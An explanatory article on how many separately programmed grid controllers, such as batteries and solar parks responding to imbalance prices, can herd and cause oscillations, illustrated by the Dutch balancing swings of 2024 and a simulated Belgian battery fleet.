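# Instability from many separately trained controllers on one electricity grid

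## How controllers on one grid affect each other

An electricity grid connects all its generators and appliances into a single electrical system. Software now controls a growing share of this equipment, including batteries, car chargers, heat pumps, and the inverters that connect solar panels and batteries to the alternating current. Each program controls one device or one company's devices. It reads a few quantities that the other programs also read, such as the frequency of the current or the latest price, and its actions slightly change those quantities. The effect of one home battery is too small to notice, but a hundred thousand that act alike can noticeably shift the frequency or price across a national system, even when every battery works exactly as its maker intended.

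### Frequency and balancing reserve

The wires of a grid store no electricity, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. Grid frequency shows whether it does. Alternating current swings back and forth 50 times a second in Europe and 60 in North America, at a rhythm set by large generators turning in step. When demand exceeds supply, the generators make up the difference from their own energy of motion and slow down, so the frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, it rises. In Britain, the routine limit is 0.5 hertz either side of 50 and the working target is 0.2, according to *What is frequency?* by NESO, the British system operator (the company that keeps supply and demand equal on a national or regional grid). *System frequency*, a guide from the German energy regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the thresholds for continental Europe: reserves start to act at a deviation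 of 0.02 hertz, protective equipment disconnects plants and networks beyond 0.2, and a fall below 47.5 hertz means an outage.

Heavy rotors have inertia, so they change speed slowly, which leaves a little time to respond to a power shortage. Solar panels and batteries do not supply inertia automatically, so when they replace rotating machines, the same shortage lowers the frequency faster.

To correct imbalances, the system operator pays generators, battery owners and large consumers to stand ready to produce or consume more or less. This balancing reserve comes in layers. *Balancing Roadmap Switzerland 2026–2030*, from the Swiss system operator Swissgrid, describes how they respond when a large power station fails. The first layer reaches full power within 30 seconds. Each device in it measures the frequency itself and responds without waiting for an instruction. Continental Europe keeps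 3,450 megawatts (MW) of this reserve ready in 2026. Within five minutes, a second layer, controlled by a signal that Swissgrid sends every second, takes over from the first and returns the frequency to 50 hertz. If the imbalance lasts longer than 15 minutes, the operator can call on a slower third layer to free the second for the next one. Britain also has a service that reacts within half a second.

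Each of these layers is a loop that measures, responds and measures again. The system operator knows roughly how much power is in each layer, and a supplier must pass a technical test before it can take part. The operator has no such estimate for the devices that respond to a price, and those devices don't have to pass a test.

### The imbalance price and passive balancing

Whoever creates the need for reserve pays for it. Every connection to a European grid has a balancing party (in law, a balance responsible party), a company that is financially responsible for the difference between its scheduled and actual electricity. Most of Europe settles that difference for each quarter-hour at the imbalance price. TenneT, the Dutch system operator, bases this price on the most expensive reserve it activated in that quarter-hour.

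Suppose a country is 100 MW short for a whole quarter-hour, and the most expensive reserve in use costs €300 per megawatt-hour (MWh). A supplier whose customers use 20 MW more than it scheduled takes 5 MWh too much and pays €1,500. A battery owner who scheduled nothing but discharges 10 MW delivers 2.5 MWh that the system needs and receives €750. If recharging later costs €80 per MWh, or €200, the owner keeps €550, ignoring losses in the battery. The owner left the schedule on purpose in response to the price, without an order from anyone, and the system operator needed 10 MW less reserve as a result. This is called passive balancing, or implicit balancing.

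If fifteen owners do the same, they discharge a total of 150 MW into a shortage of 100 MW, leaving the country with a surplus of 50 MW. The system operator then has to call reserve in the other direction. If that reserve sets the price at, for example, −€50, each owner pays €125 for energy it expected to sell for €750. The fifteen owners have overreacted, meaning that their combined response was larger than the disturbance and created an imbalance of the opposite sign.

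How strongly the price encourages such behaviour depends on its design. Under single pricing, a party that helps the system receives the same price that a party causing the problem pays. Under dual pricing, the helper receives less, often so little that it makes more sense to stick to the schedule. *Assessment of the Imbalance Settlement Harmonisation Methodology* (2026), a Compass Lexecon report for the association of European system operators, counts 24 countries that now use single pricing. The Netherlands, Spain and Portugal still use dual pricing, though sometimes only in quarter-hours when the operator has called reserve in both directions. National rules also differ. Norway uses single pricing, but its contracts forbid passive balancing. Germany does not formally allow it either, yet *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information* (Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb, 2026)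 finds strong signs that German companies practise it.

There are good reasons to want passive balancing. When Belgium adopted single pricing in 2012, small heat-and-power plants in greenhouses voluntarily began to follow the published figures and provided up to 200 MW of support. Belgian wind and solar capacity has since grown about four and a half times, while the volume of contracted reserve has stayed stable, and Tolstrup and colleagues give passive balancing part of the credit. Switzerland switched to single pricing in January 2026, and over the next two months its average imbalance was 23.6% lower than in December. That comparison covers a short period, however, and across Europe average imbalances are higher in single-price countries (2.9% of load) than in the others (2.2%). Compass Lexecon warns against inferring causation from any of these figures. The Belgian record is more persuasive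 than the Swiss one, if only because it covers twelve years.

The age of the information companies receive about the system matters a good deal. Some system operators publish the state of the system within the quarter-hour, while others hold it back for 10 to 15 minutes because they are wary of strategic behaviour. Belgium publishes a provisional price every minute, and *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues, 2026) puts the delay before companies receive it at two minutes.

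Settlement also depends only on the average power over the quarter-hour. A battery can deliver 2.5 MWh as 10 MW for fifteen minutes or as 30 MW for the last five, and the payment is the same. Controllers have a reason to wait, because estimates of the final price improve towards the end. When many batteries wait and then discharge together, power on the grid can swing abruptly even if the average looks normal.

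Some traders bet on imbalance without owning a battery or any other physical plant. *Speculative Imbalance Positions by Non-Physical Traders* (2026), a study of the British market, treats this as a separate practice from passive balancing, a term it reserves for parties with physical plant.

Elia, the Belgian system operator, makes the same distinction as *Speculative Imbalance Positions by Non-Physical Traders* and admits only parties with physical assets, because it could not correct the simultaneous mistakes of many financial traders in real time.

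### Fixed rules, optimisers and learned controllers

The programs that respond to these signals fall into three broad kinds. One kind is a fixed rule written by a person. For example, a battery in the first layer of reserve turns each measured deviation in frequency into a set amount of power. Another fixed rule is to charge below one price and discharge above a second. The batteries that Bruninx and colleagues simulate follow this rule, but the researchers chose the two threshold prices by fitting them to data from 2022, so it is best described as a fixed rule with fitted settings.

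An optimiser with a forecast instead predicts prices for the coming hours, computes the schedule that would earn the most within the battery's limits, carries out the first step, and starts again when new data arrive. *Rolling intrinsic for battery valuation in day-ahead and intraday markets* (Oeltz and Pfingsten, 2025) treats this repeated re-optimisation as a realistic model of how batteries trade. The same method also works for electric cars. In *A congestion-dependent imbalance pricing mechanism for regions allowing passive balancing* (2025), a simulated company decides every quarter-hour how much power its customers' cars should buy, given the current imbalance price and 25 scenarios for later prices. The forecast inside an optimiser often comes from a learned model, but the optimiser computes its decision from an objective and limits that somebody wrote down.

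A learned controller follows a rule derived from data or trial and error instead of one written by hand. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, typically in a simulated market, and adjusts them to increase a numerical reward such as profit. The result is a function, often a neural network, that takes in the battery's charge, the time and recent prices and returns a power setting.

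Automated trading is in everyday use. RenewEconomy describes "autobidders" in Australia that estimate when electricity will be most valuable, turn the estimate into bids and revise them as the market moves. The Australian Energy Regulator's bulletin *Automated bidding and utilisation of third party services* (2026) tells companies to keep appropriate oversight of such software, and singles out arrangements in which bids go straight to the market operator without the company being able to verify or adjust them. People are still involved. The battery company Fluence explains in its *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) that a trader often changes a setting and an algorithm then produces and submits the new bid. Eurelectric, the European industry association, reports that an optimiser at the Irish utility ESB recommends battery trades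 to human traders.

It is harder to establish how much of this automated trading uses learned controllers. Entrix, a company that trades on behalf of battery owners, had 3 gigawatts under contract by March 2026. It describes its trading as "AI-driven" in Tech.eu's *Entrix raises €43M as contracted battery storage portfolio reaches 3GW* (2026), but that could equally mean a learned forecast feeding an optimiser. Much of the capacity was also not yet operating. Energy-Storage.news' *European BESS route-to-market optimisers Entrix, GridBeyond raise €55 million* reports 70 systems already under management and 2 gigawatts due to start during 2026. EPRI (2023), an American research institute for the electricity industry, described a test of reinforcement learning on a real battery system. *Model Predictive Control-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines reinforcement learning with an optimiser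 for passive balancing, but as research. There is therefore good public evidence that large fleets are traded automatically, but little that they use learned controllers. Owners of cars and heat pumps do not yet offer much flexibility on the Swiss balancing markets, so these devices lag behind batteries there.

System operators also use automation. Since April 2025, an "AI-supported" optimiser at Swissgrid has activated the slower reserve automatically, using forecasts of the imbalance and of prices. Now that Switzerland has single pricing, the optimiser can be forecasting an imbalance that other programs are changing at the same time.

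A given response affects the grid in the same way whether a person or a training run produced it, but learning may still matter indirectly. A controller trained on past prices learns from a period when its own fleet was small or absent, so the data contain almost no price feedback, the effect of a fleet's own buying and selling on the price it responds to. A forecast fitted to the same data has the same gap. Bruninx and colleagues observe that earlier research on passive balancing mostly improved one company's strategy at a time, an approach that cannot show what happens when every company adopts that strategy.

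### Oscillation, synchronised response and correlated failure

Devices can cause problems together in three ways, which are easy to confuse because each shows up on a chart as many machines changing at once.

Oscillation through feedback needs a closed loop. The devices read a signal, their response changes it, and they respond to the change. The swings on the Dutch balancing market in 2024 arose this way. Inverters can also oscillate this way without a market, through the voltage and frequency they share.

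Controllers can synchronise just by responding to the same signal, even if their actions don't affect it. Suppose the market has fixed tomorrow's prices by this afternoon, and the cheapest hour begins at two in the morning. If 100,000 cars start charging then at 7 kW each, demand jumps by 700 MW. This creates a rebound peak, a new peak in demand in the hour that was cheap because demand was low. Feedback may come later, if the peak makes that hour expensive the next day and all the cars move to another hour.

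In a correlated failure, many devices make the same mistake because they share data, software or settings. These errors add up instead of largely cancelling, as independent errors do in a big fleet. Tolstrup and colleagues include the example of 26 April 2025, when a solar forecast that was wrong by about a gigawatt left Belgium with a large surplus of electricity. Shared settings can do the same damage as shared forecasts, and Britain has run a programme to change the settings of small generators so that fewer disconnect when the grid's frequency changes.

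One way to tell the three problems apart is to imagine holding the signal at its last value. An oscillation that depends on feedback would die out. The cars would still start charging at two o'clock, but random starting times would spread them out. A shared forecasting error would remain after both changes, and only a better or different forecast would remove it.

### Loop gain

A few lines of arithmetic are enough to show how feedback turns useful devices into a harmful fleet. Suppose the system operator publishes the shortage once per round, where a round might be a minute or a quarter of an hour, and a fleet of batteries answers the last published figure. Then

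x(t+1) = d − K·x(t)

where d is the shortage that would exist without the fleet, x(t) is the shortage left over in round t, which balancing reserve has to cover, and K is the loop gain: the megawatts by which the whole fleet responds to one megawatt of imbalance. It equals the number of devices times the response of each.

In this example, there is a lasting shortage of 100 MW, and each battery discharges 0.01 MW for every megawatt of published shortage. Each battery can charge or discharge at no more than 2 MW. Fifty batteries give K = 0.5, and 120 give K = 1.2. Negative numbers in the table are surpluses.

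| Round | 50 batteries, K = 0.5 (MW) | 120 batteries, K = 1.2 (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | −20 |
| 2 | 75 | 124 |
| 3 | 62.5 | −48.8 |
| 4 | 68.8 | 158.6 |
| 5 | 65.6 | −90.3 |
| 6 | 67.2 | 208.3 |
| 7 | 66.4 | −140 |
| 8 | 66.8 | 268 |

With the smaller fleet, the shortage oscillates before settling near 67 MW, a third less than it was originally. The larger fleet overshoots immediately, and each correction overshoots by more than the last until the batteries reach their combined limit of 240 MW in round 7. The grid then alternates between a surplus of 140 MW and a shortage of 268 MW for as long as the underlying shortage of 100 MW persists.

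Each round multiplies the system's distance from its resting point, d/(1+K), by −K. Because the multiplier is negative, the system swings from one side of that point to the other. The swings shrink if K is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. If K is exactly 1, they repeat at the same size, in this example between 100 and 0.

Each battery behaves the same way in the group of 120 as in the group of 50. A test of any single battery would find a loop gain of 0.01, which is no cause for concern. The instability comes from the combined loop gain of all 120 batteries, which no owner sees.

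When batteries respond to a price instead of the shortage itself, K has a third factor, the price change per megawatt of imbalance. If each battery adds 0.02 MW per euro of price increase and the price rises by €0.50 per megawatt of shortage, fifty batteries again give K = 0.5. If another company's power station closes and cheap reserve becomes scarce, the price might rise by €1.20 per megawatt instead. The same fifty batteries then give K = 1.2, and the fleet can become unstable.

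Averages can hide these swings. The mean of 268 and −140 MW is 64 MW, slightly better than the calm fleet's 67 MW. Bruninx and colleagues found the same effect in their simulation of Belgium. As they added batteries, the minute-by-minute imbalances changed clearly, but the quarter-hour averages used for companies' settlements hardly moved.

### Delay, ramp limits and diversity

Real batteries can move to a new target gradually. If each one moves halfway to its target in every round, the fleet of 120 takes the shortage from 100 to 40, 46 and then 45.4 MW. The shortage settles at a lower level than it did with the fleet of 50, so more devices are an advantage again if they move gradually. Moving halfway each round raises the largest stable loop gain from 1 to 3.

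Delay removes much of that advantage. If the published figure is one round older, the limit for the same half-step fleet falls from 3 to 2, and if it is two rounds older, to about 1.56, because the batteries keep responding to a shortage they have already removed. Delay also does harm when the disturbance is brief, since a response that arrives after the shortage has ended creates a new surplus. Some system operators publish late to discourage strategic behaviour, which may therefore keep some companies out of passive balancing but make those who remain harder to stabilise.

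A ramp limit, a cap on how fast power may change, has a more modest effect. If the original fleet of 120 may change its total output by no more than 30 MW per round, the loop stays unstable and never settles, but the swing stops growing at 30 MW. The shortage then moves between about 29 and 59 MW, instead of reaching 268 and −140. The limit also slows the response to a sudden, genuine loss of power. Tolstrup and colleagues report that Elia is considering ramp restrictions for batteries and also plans to publish price forecasts to avoid oscillations.

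Varying when controllers update makes the grid more stable. If the 120 batteries are split into two halves that update in alternate rounds, each holding its setting while the other moves, the largest stable loop gain doubles from 1 to 2. This is because the second half responds to a measurement that already includes the first half's change. Varying the price thresholds also helps. Batteries that switch fully on at one shared price all respond at once to a tiny change around it, whereas a spread of thresholds makes their total response change gradually with price.

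Differences in the controllers' timing and thresholds don't lower their total response, so a large enough fleet can still overwhelm the grid. These differences are also easy to lose. Sixty battery owners who write their own programs will end up with different timing and thresholds without trying, but they may not if they all hire the same trading company, unless it staggers their batteries on purpose.

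## The Dutch balancing oscillations of 2024

In 2024, the Dutch electricity system began to swing between surplus and shortage within minutes, at times by a gigawatt. TenneT concluded that many companies were reacting at the same time and too fast to data it publishes so they can help balance the system.

### A market that invites a fast response

The Netherlands encourages passive balancing. Every minute, TenneT publishes how much reserve it has activated and the prices of the bids in use, with a two-minute delay. According to TenneT's *Imbalance Pricing System* (2022), the purpose is to let every company, including those whose reserve TenneT has not called, estimate the state of the system and earn money by improving it. The main figure, the balance delta, is upward reserve (more production or less consumption, to cover a shortage) minus downward reserve (less production or more consumption,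 to absorb a surplus). It is a snapshot from the middle of each minute. According to TenneT's *Balance delta* page, bids activated between two snapshots can still change the final price. Companies therefore act on delayed and incomplete information.

The fullest account of the oscillations is *Codewijzigingsvoorstel beperking regelsnelheid passief meeregelen*, a March 2025 proposal in which Netbeheer Nederland, the association of Dutch grid operators, asked the regulator to limit how fast plants may react to the balance delta. Two trade associations, Energie-Nederland and Energy Storage NL, attached comments. Both sides agree that passive balancing worked well for years and meant TenneT had to activate little reserve. The trade associations also accept that the oscillations came after many solar parks, wind parks and batteries joined in, because these can change their output far faster than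 a gas-fired power station.

TenneT saw the fast switching mainly when the price for downward reserve was low. Producers can then earn money by stopping production. If the imbalance price is −€100 per MWh, a solar park that delivers 5 MWh less than it scheduled receives €500. Most parks would lose a subsidy by stopping, so each has a strike price, for example −€40, below which it shuts down completely. Parks with similar subsidies therefore switch at similar prices.

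### The evidence for a common cause

Netbeheer Nederland's proposal includes a chart of one morning on which the national imbalance swung with an amplitude of 1 GW between eight and ten o'clock. Below it are meter readings from four large, unnamed sites, all of which switched on and off very quickly during the same two hours. The grid operators argue that weather is an unlikely explanation for such simultaneous changes, and they are surely right. The balance delta is the obvious candidate for the trigger, because companies can see from it minute by minute which direction pays. The readings alone do not prove this, since the four sites could have followed another common signal.

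A second chart compares each minute's imbalance with the average for its quarter-hour, which isolates the swings that are not counted in settlement. The typical difference rose from about 40 MW in November and December 2023 to about 60 MW in July and August 2024. Even 60 MW is small next to 1 GW, so the largest swings must have been occasional.

In November 2024, TenneT publicly reported persistent oscillations of up to 1 GW in its activated reserve. Lips and Lens (2025), in *Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing*, quote TenneT's warning that the oscillations "pose a risk to the system stability of the entire continent". Oscillations of this size are a continental risk because all of continental Europe shares one frequency, and a gigawatt is roughly a third of the first-layer reserve that the whole area keeps ready. Other European system operators had repeatedly complained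 to TenneT about its effect on the frequency.

### How two-minute-old data produce a swing

Suppose the Netherlands has a surplus of 300 MW from 9:00 on a sunny morning, and the price is low enough for 800 MW of solar parks to earn more by stopping. Each park stops when data for the latest published minute show downward reserve in use, and restarts when they show upward reserve in use. Switching takes less than a minute.

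The data for 9:00 come out at 9:02. By 9:03 all the parks have stopped, which turns the surplus of 300 MW into a shortage of 500 MW. The figures published at 9:03 and 9:04 are for 9:01 and 9:02, when there was a surplus, so the parks stay off. At 9:05 the companies see the shortage, and by 9:06 the parks are running again and the surplus is back. The cycle repeats every six minutes. In terms of the earlier battery example, the loop gain is far too high, because even a small surplus makes the companies switch off all 800 MW.

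TenneT's own reserve can make the swing larger. Since July 2022, TenneT's *aFRR manual for BSPs* has required suppliers of automatic reserve to be able to change their output by 20% per minute, so a supplier that just meets this standard needs five minutes to reach full power. In the example, upward reserve starts to build at 9:03 and is still producing when the parks return at 9:06, so it adds to the surplus. TenneT told a meeting of grid users in February 2025 that when the market reacts faster than the reserve can, the reserve is always late and the swings reinforce themselves.

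### Regulation state 2

The Dutch imbalance price depends on the regulation state that TenneT assigns to each quarter-hour. The state is +1 if TenneT called only upward reserve, and everyone then settles at the upward price. It is −1 if TenneT called only downward reserve, and everyone then settles at the downward price. The state is 0 if TenneT called neither, and generally 2 if it called both.

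TenneT makes an exception for a quarter-hour in which the system moves in one direction throughout. If the balance delta goes from −200 MW to −50 MW and then to 100 MW, it never falls, so TenneT still applies a single price and the label is +1. If it goes from −200 MW to 100 MW and back to −50 MW, the label is 2. An oscillation reverses direction by definition, so quarter-hours with large swings tend to be labelled 2.

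Two prices then apply. A company that delivered too little pays the upward price, and a company that delivered too much receives only the downward price, which may be negative. Suppose the upward price is €300 per MWh and the downward price is −€100 per MWh. The solar park that stopped generating expected to receive €500 for its missing 5 MWh, but it pays €1,500. A battery owner who discharged 5 MWh a few minutes later to help with the shortage pays €500. Both did what looked profitable from the data when they acted, and both lose money, while a company that kept to its schedule owes nothing.

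The companies cannot know the label in advance. In its 2021 application to keep the two-price rule, *Aanvraag voor continuering van toepassing dual pricing*, TenneT acknowledged that the incentive can change during a quarter-hour and cost money to companies that followed it at the start. It defended the rule by arguing that when the system needs reserve in both directions, companies help most by leaving their output unchanged, and a single price would reward some of them for changing it. At the time, TenneT aimed to keep state 2 below 10% of all quarter-hours. The March 2025 proposal includes extreme days on which state 2 reached 75%.

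The rule should in principle discourage companies from all reacting the same way, since those that overshoot together all get a bad price. However, Dutch companies can reduce this penalty by trading with one another until ten o'clock on the morning after delivery. A company that was short of electricity can buy from one that had too much, and both avoid the unfavourable prices. The trade associations considered restricting this late trading but set the idea aside as unsuitable or too slow.

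### The countermeasures

TenneT's quickest step was to raise its publication delay from two minutes to five, at nine in the morning on 3 December 2024. It meant the change to be temporary. Its stated aim, which Lips and Lens quote, was to make the result of any response less certain. Fewer companies should respond if they are less sure that doing so will pay.

The grid operator also increased the amount of reserve it planned for and began to redesign the controller that activates it. Under the new approach, the controller activates less reserve when the imbalance is swinging strongly, because reserve that arrives out of step with a swing makes it larger. Companies watch activated reserve rather than the imbalance itself, so a controller that ignores brief swings also gives them a steadier signal. It activates reserve in both directions less often, too.

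The grid operators considered ending publication of the data. They rejected this because TenneT would then have to buy much more reserve, which would tie up flexible plants that the country also needs to secure supply and relieve overloaded lines. The trade associations instead wanted faster and more detailed data. At the February 2025 meeting, Energie-Nederland asked whether companies would hold back on their own if they could see the imbalance in real time. TenneT agreed that they would, but refused to publish the real-time imbalance because a company with perfect information could also deliberately push the system the wrong way and profit from the resulting price.

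The most ambitious measure was the ramp limit. Any plant, battery or large consumer responding to the balance delta would have to change its power by no more than 20% of its capacity per minute, or 100 MW per minute if it was larger than 500 MW. Equipment that could not meet the limit would have to stop responding to the balance delta. Grid operators chose 20% to match the pace of automatic reserve. The limit did not apply to changes a grid operator instructed or to a company's efforts to balance its own customers and plants.

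TenneT had already asked companies several times to keep to 20% voluntarily. Some replied that they would not until the grid code required it, because their competitors might not comply. A company that slows down alone loses income and barely reduces the swing.

The trade associations doubted that the rule would last, because solar, wind and storage capacity is growing quickly and 5,000 MW of responsive plants could still move by 1,000 MW per minute under the limit. TenneT answered that its reserve could keep up with anything that moved at 20% per minute. This is true only if the reserve is about as large as the fleet it has to follow, since 20% of a small reserve is far fewer megawatts than 20% of a large fleet. The associations also objected that the rule would be hard to enforce, because nobody was sure which companies caused the oscillations and a company could always say that it had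 moved for a reason the rule allowed.

### Why later data may not help

The table below extends the solar example to test the two main measures. It leaves out TenneT's reserve and assumes that all 800 MW of solar parks keep responding. Negative numbers are shortages.

| Age of the data | Ramp limit | Range of the swing (MW) | Length of one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | none | +300 to −500 | 6 minutes |
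| 5 minutes | none | +300 to −500 | 12 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 20% per minute | +300 to −340 | 9 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 20% per minute | +300 to −500 | 16 minutes |

With older data, the swing is just as large, but each half of it lasts longer. The reserve then has time to reach full power in one direction just as the parks switch in the other. The ramp limit reduces the swing, because the data show that the surplus has disappeared before the parks have all stopped. With data five minutes old, the limit no longer helps, because the parks have time to shut down completely even at 20% per minute.

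The longer delay can therefore help only by discouraging companies from responding. If half of the parks stopped responding, the worst shortage would be 100 MW instead of 500, and if fewer than 300 MW kept responding, there would be no overshoot. TenneT was relying on this deterrence. Lips and Lens, who modelled the choice as a game between two companies, think the delay could backfire by leading companies to decide later in the quarter-hour, when an overreaction is more likely in their model.

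There is little evidence from the field. In February 2025, TenneT said that the situation had improved slightly but that the swings were still larger than it could manage well. However, it was comparing winter weeks with earlier ones, and solar parks produce little in winter. At the same meeting, TenneT insisted that any evaluation of the ramp limit should cover a full year because of seasonal effects. An evaluation of the delay should do so for the same reason.

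### What happened next

Spectral, a company that develops models to control solar and wind parks, reports in its post *The Dutch Imbalance Market* (2025) that by October 2025 TenneT had gone back to the shorter delay and was adjusting its reserve controller instead. Spectral also reports that regulation state 2 became 50% more common despite the longer delay. Its chart covering 2023 to 2025 shows state 2 equally often with a two-minute delay as with a five-minute one. It is unclear exactly which periods the 50% figure compares, but neither figure is evidence that the delay reduced the problem. TenneT's more favourable remark could still be correct, because a swing can become smaller and still cross from surplus to shortage.

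Some of the increase in state 2 may come not from passive balancing but from PICASSO, a European platform that TenneT had also joined. PICASSO activates automatic reserve wherever it is cheapest. When Dutch bids are cheap, it can use them to meet a neighbouring country's needs, which can enlarge the imbalance in the Netherlands.

Passive balancing also became less profitable. Spectral calculated what a solar or wind park could have earned by switching off at the right moments with a perfect forecast of the imbalance price. Between 2023/24 and 2024/25, these potential earnings fell by 53 to 71% for solar and by 44 to 63% for wind. Since the calculation assumes perfect forecasts, bad predictions cannot explain the fall. VEMW, which represents business energy users, told the February 2025 meeting that its members were responding less than before because the benefits no longer outweighed the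 burden. Lower profits may reduce the number of parties responding together, which the delay did not do, but only slowly, and new batteries are still being added.

The grid operators withdrew the proposed ramp limit on 15 January 2026, before it took effect, in Netbeheer Nederland's *Intrekken codewijzigingsvoorstel operationele maximale regelsnelheid* (2026). The regulator, ACM, could not see how they would check that a given plant was responding to the balance delta. The trade associations had raised the same objection a year earlier. The grid operators promised a broader proposal during 2026, with more attention to enforcement. ACM had separately required batteries and other storage of between 1 and 50 MW to change their output by at least 1% and at most 20% per minute, but Energie-Nederland reports that ACM dropped this requirement after the grid operators conceded it was unnecessary.

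Changes to the reserve are further along. Since September 2025, TenneT has been moving in stages from setting its reserve needs every six months to setting them every day. ACM's *Besluit van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt van 22 januari 2026* (2026) completed the legal basis for this from 1 March 2026 and made clear that TenneT may contract more automatic reserve than the minimum if operations require it. ACM cites errors in wind and solar forecasts and the failure of large connections as its reasons, and does not mention the oscillations. But the minimum amount of automatic reserve depends on how far the imbalance in individual minutes departs from the quarter-hour average, so larger swings within the quarter-hour oblige TenneT to buy more, whoever causes them.

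### The part played by home batteries

Some of the responding capacity is in people's homes. Aggregators are companies that control many customers' devices as if they were one large plant. Zonneplan, a Dutch aggregator of home batteries, has built its business on passive balancing. *aFRR Bidding Strategies for Home Battery Aggregators* (van Rooij, 2025) studies this strategy using the company's internal documents and interviews with its employees. The thesis attributes the oscillations and the high frequency of state 2 to the sudden, simultaneous use of such strategies across the market, but it does not measure how much Zonneplan contributed.

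In van Rooij's reconstruction of Zonneplan's results from January 2024 to March 2025, revenue grew at first and then declined from August 2024. The main cause of the decline was the rising cost of charging the batteries. State 2 also contributed, even though late trading and the variety of its other customers protected Zonneplan from some of the risk.

In the thesis, Van Rooij also tests whether the same batteries would earn more by selling automatic reserve to TenneT. In that market, TenneT pays batteries to follow its instructions, including in state 2. The best of three simulated bidding strategies based its bids on day-ahead prices and earned more than passive balancing throughout the period. The trade associations had expected the opposite, because TenneT buys only a limited volume in each quarter-hour. The simulation simplifies the bidding, and prices could fall if every aggregator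 switched to this market. Still, switching would address the cause of the swings more directly than a delay does, because TenneT would know how much power was responding and could tell the batteries when to stop.

Home batteries that respond to the national imbalance signal can also increase peak load on the local grid, because the batteries in one street share a cable. An exploratory analysis by the Dutch consultancy CE Delft, *LS-netcongestie door kortetermijnmarktprikkels* (2025), found that devices responding together to the national imbalance could add to the local peak in about 200 quarter-hours. The local grid operator cannot predict these peaks, because the signal appears only shortly beforehand. CE Delft expects this use of small devices to change, since the national imbalance is limited in size and large batteries will soon meet most of the need.

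### What is known about the software

No public account identifies the programs that drove the swings. Lips and Lens describe the companies' control and decision structures as unknown, and give this as one reason to doubt that TenneT's measures would work. The meter readings from the four large sites show switching on and off within minutes for two hours, which looks like the work of software rather than traders at a screen. A fixed price threshold would produce such abrupt changes, but an optimiser or a learned controller could well do the same if stopping completely was the most profitable choice.

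The case is therefore good evidence of automated herding, but it doesn't show whether learned controllers behave the same way. Forecasting models were in use by 2025, but Spectral's comparison implies that many parks still ran on fixed rules. Spectral reports that rules which had worked well in 2023 and 2024 now earned less or even lost money, and urges owners to adopt better forecasts. Its latest model captured 41% of the revenue available with perfect foresight for solar parks and 25% for wind parks, so companies still have good reason to replace their fixed rules.

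## A simulated battery fleet on the Belgian balancing market

The Dutch records contain gigawatt swings but not the total capacity of the plants that caused them, so they can't show how large a fleet has to be before it does more harm than good. Bruninx and colleagues looked for that size in Belgium, where companies have a similar incentive, by gradually adding batteries to a simulated market. Up to about 200 MW, the extra batteries made balancing cheaper. From about 450 MW, balancing cost more than it had without them.

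### Belgium since 2012

Before 2012, Belgian prices gave companies little reason to help balance the system. A company with a surplus during a national shortage received only 92% of the market price for it, and a company that was short during a national surplus paid 109%. Tolstrup and colleagues report that when imbalances were large, companies that happened to be helping went back to their own schedules, which made the national imbalance worse. Shortages and surpluses often lasted all day, and Elia frequently needed emergency support from neighbouring operators, even though the system had only 3,000 MW of wind and solar.

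Single pricing removed the penalty for going off schedule in a direction that helped balance the grid. The greenhouse power plants that began to follow Elia's figures in mid-2012 had a combined capacity of about 500 MW, and Elia had not planned for their response. Larger companies stayed out at first because they feared being held liable if something went wrong on the grid while they were off schedule. They joined after Elia changed the contract in mid-2013. Elia kept the right to ask companies to return to a balanced position.

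Elia also began to publish more data, including the provisional price that the simulated batteries follow. Each minute, Elia calculates this price by applying the price formula to everything that has happened since the quarter-hour began, but only the last value in each quarter-hour determines payment.

### The simulated loop

The simulation replays 2023 one minute at a time. For each minute, the model adds the output of the simulated batteries to Belgium's recorded imbalance. It then covers the total at the lowest cost, choosing from the bids that reserve suppliers submitted that year. It uses automatic reserve first, and the slower manual reserve only once the automatic reserve has run out. It calculates the running price from the reserve activated so far. The batteries receive this price two minutes later and adjust their power, which changes the imbalance that reserve has to cover next.

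Each battery can run for two hours at full power, and is always either at full power or idle. The researchers fitted the price thresholds for charging and discharging to 2022 prices, separately for three groups of owners. The owners of 20% of the capacity care only about expected profit. The owners of another 60% give equal weight to expected profit and to the average result in the worst 5% of cases. The remaining 20% belongs to cautious owners, who give those worst cases 80% of the weight and therefore wait for more extreme prices.

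### Where help turns to harm

With 200 MW of added batteries, balancing costs were about 12.5% lower than without them. This figure includes the cost of activating reserve and payments to and from the battery owners, but not payments to and from other companies, which the researchers could not observe.

The saving arises because Elia calls the cheapest reserve first, so a battery that responds to a high price replaces the most expensive bids in use. Adding up to 200 MW of batteries also made imbalances above 150 MW less common. But an on/off battery responds the same way to a shortage of 60 MW as to one of 400 MW, if both push the price over its threshold. As the fleet grows, more of Belgium's imbalances are smaller than the response they trigger. Elia must then pay for reserve in the opposite direction, and settlement with the battery owners recovers only part of that cost.

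Costs are lowest at 200 MW. Between 200 and 450 MW, the fleet as a whole still saves money, but each additional battery reduces the saving.

A simplified example shows why these overshoots barely show up in the quarter-hour averages. Suppose 300 MW of batteries with identical thresholds meet a steady shortage of 120 MW. The batteries act on the average imbalance since the start of the quarter-hour, as it stood two minutes earlier. They discharge if that average is a shortage of more than 25 MW, charge if it is a surplus of more than 25 MW, and otherwise stay idle. Negative numbers are shortages.

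| Minutes | Batteries | Imbalance in each minute (MW) | Average so far (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | idle | −120 | −120 |
| 3–4 | discharging | +180 | +30 |
| 5 | idle | −120 | 0 |
| 6 | charging | −420 | −70 |
| 7 | idle | −120 | −77 |
| 8–10 | discharging | +180 | 0 |
| 11–14 | idle | −120 | −34 |
| 15 | discharging | +180 | −20 |

The average shortage for the quarter-hour falls from 120 MW to 20 MW, but reserve has had to cover a surplus of 180 MW in some minutes and a shortage of 420 MW in another. The batteries respond to the running average, so they keep moving it back towards zero, however large the swings between minutes become. Over the whole simulated year, the quarter-hour averages hardly improved, presumably because overshoots in some quarter-hours cancelled out the help in others.

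Profit per megawatt fell steeply as the fleet grew to 200 MW, then more slowly. It was still positive above 450 MW, when the fleet was already raising Elia's costs. Owners settle on their average over the quarter-hour, so they don't pay for all the reserve that the swings require. A single battery hardly changes the total, so no single owner has much reason to stop. However, the profit figures leave out grid fees and the price of the battery, so they suggest that existing owners would carry on, but not that anyone would build more.

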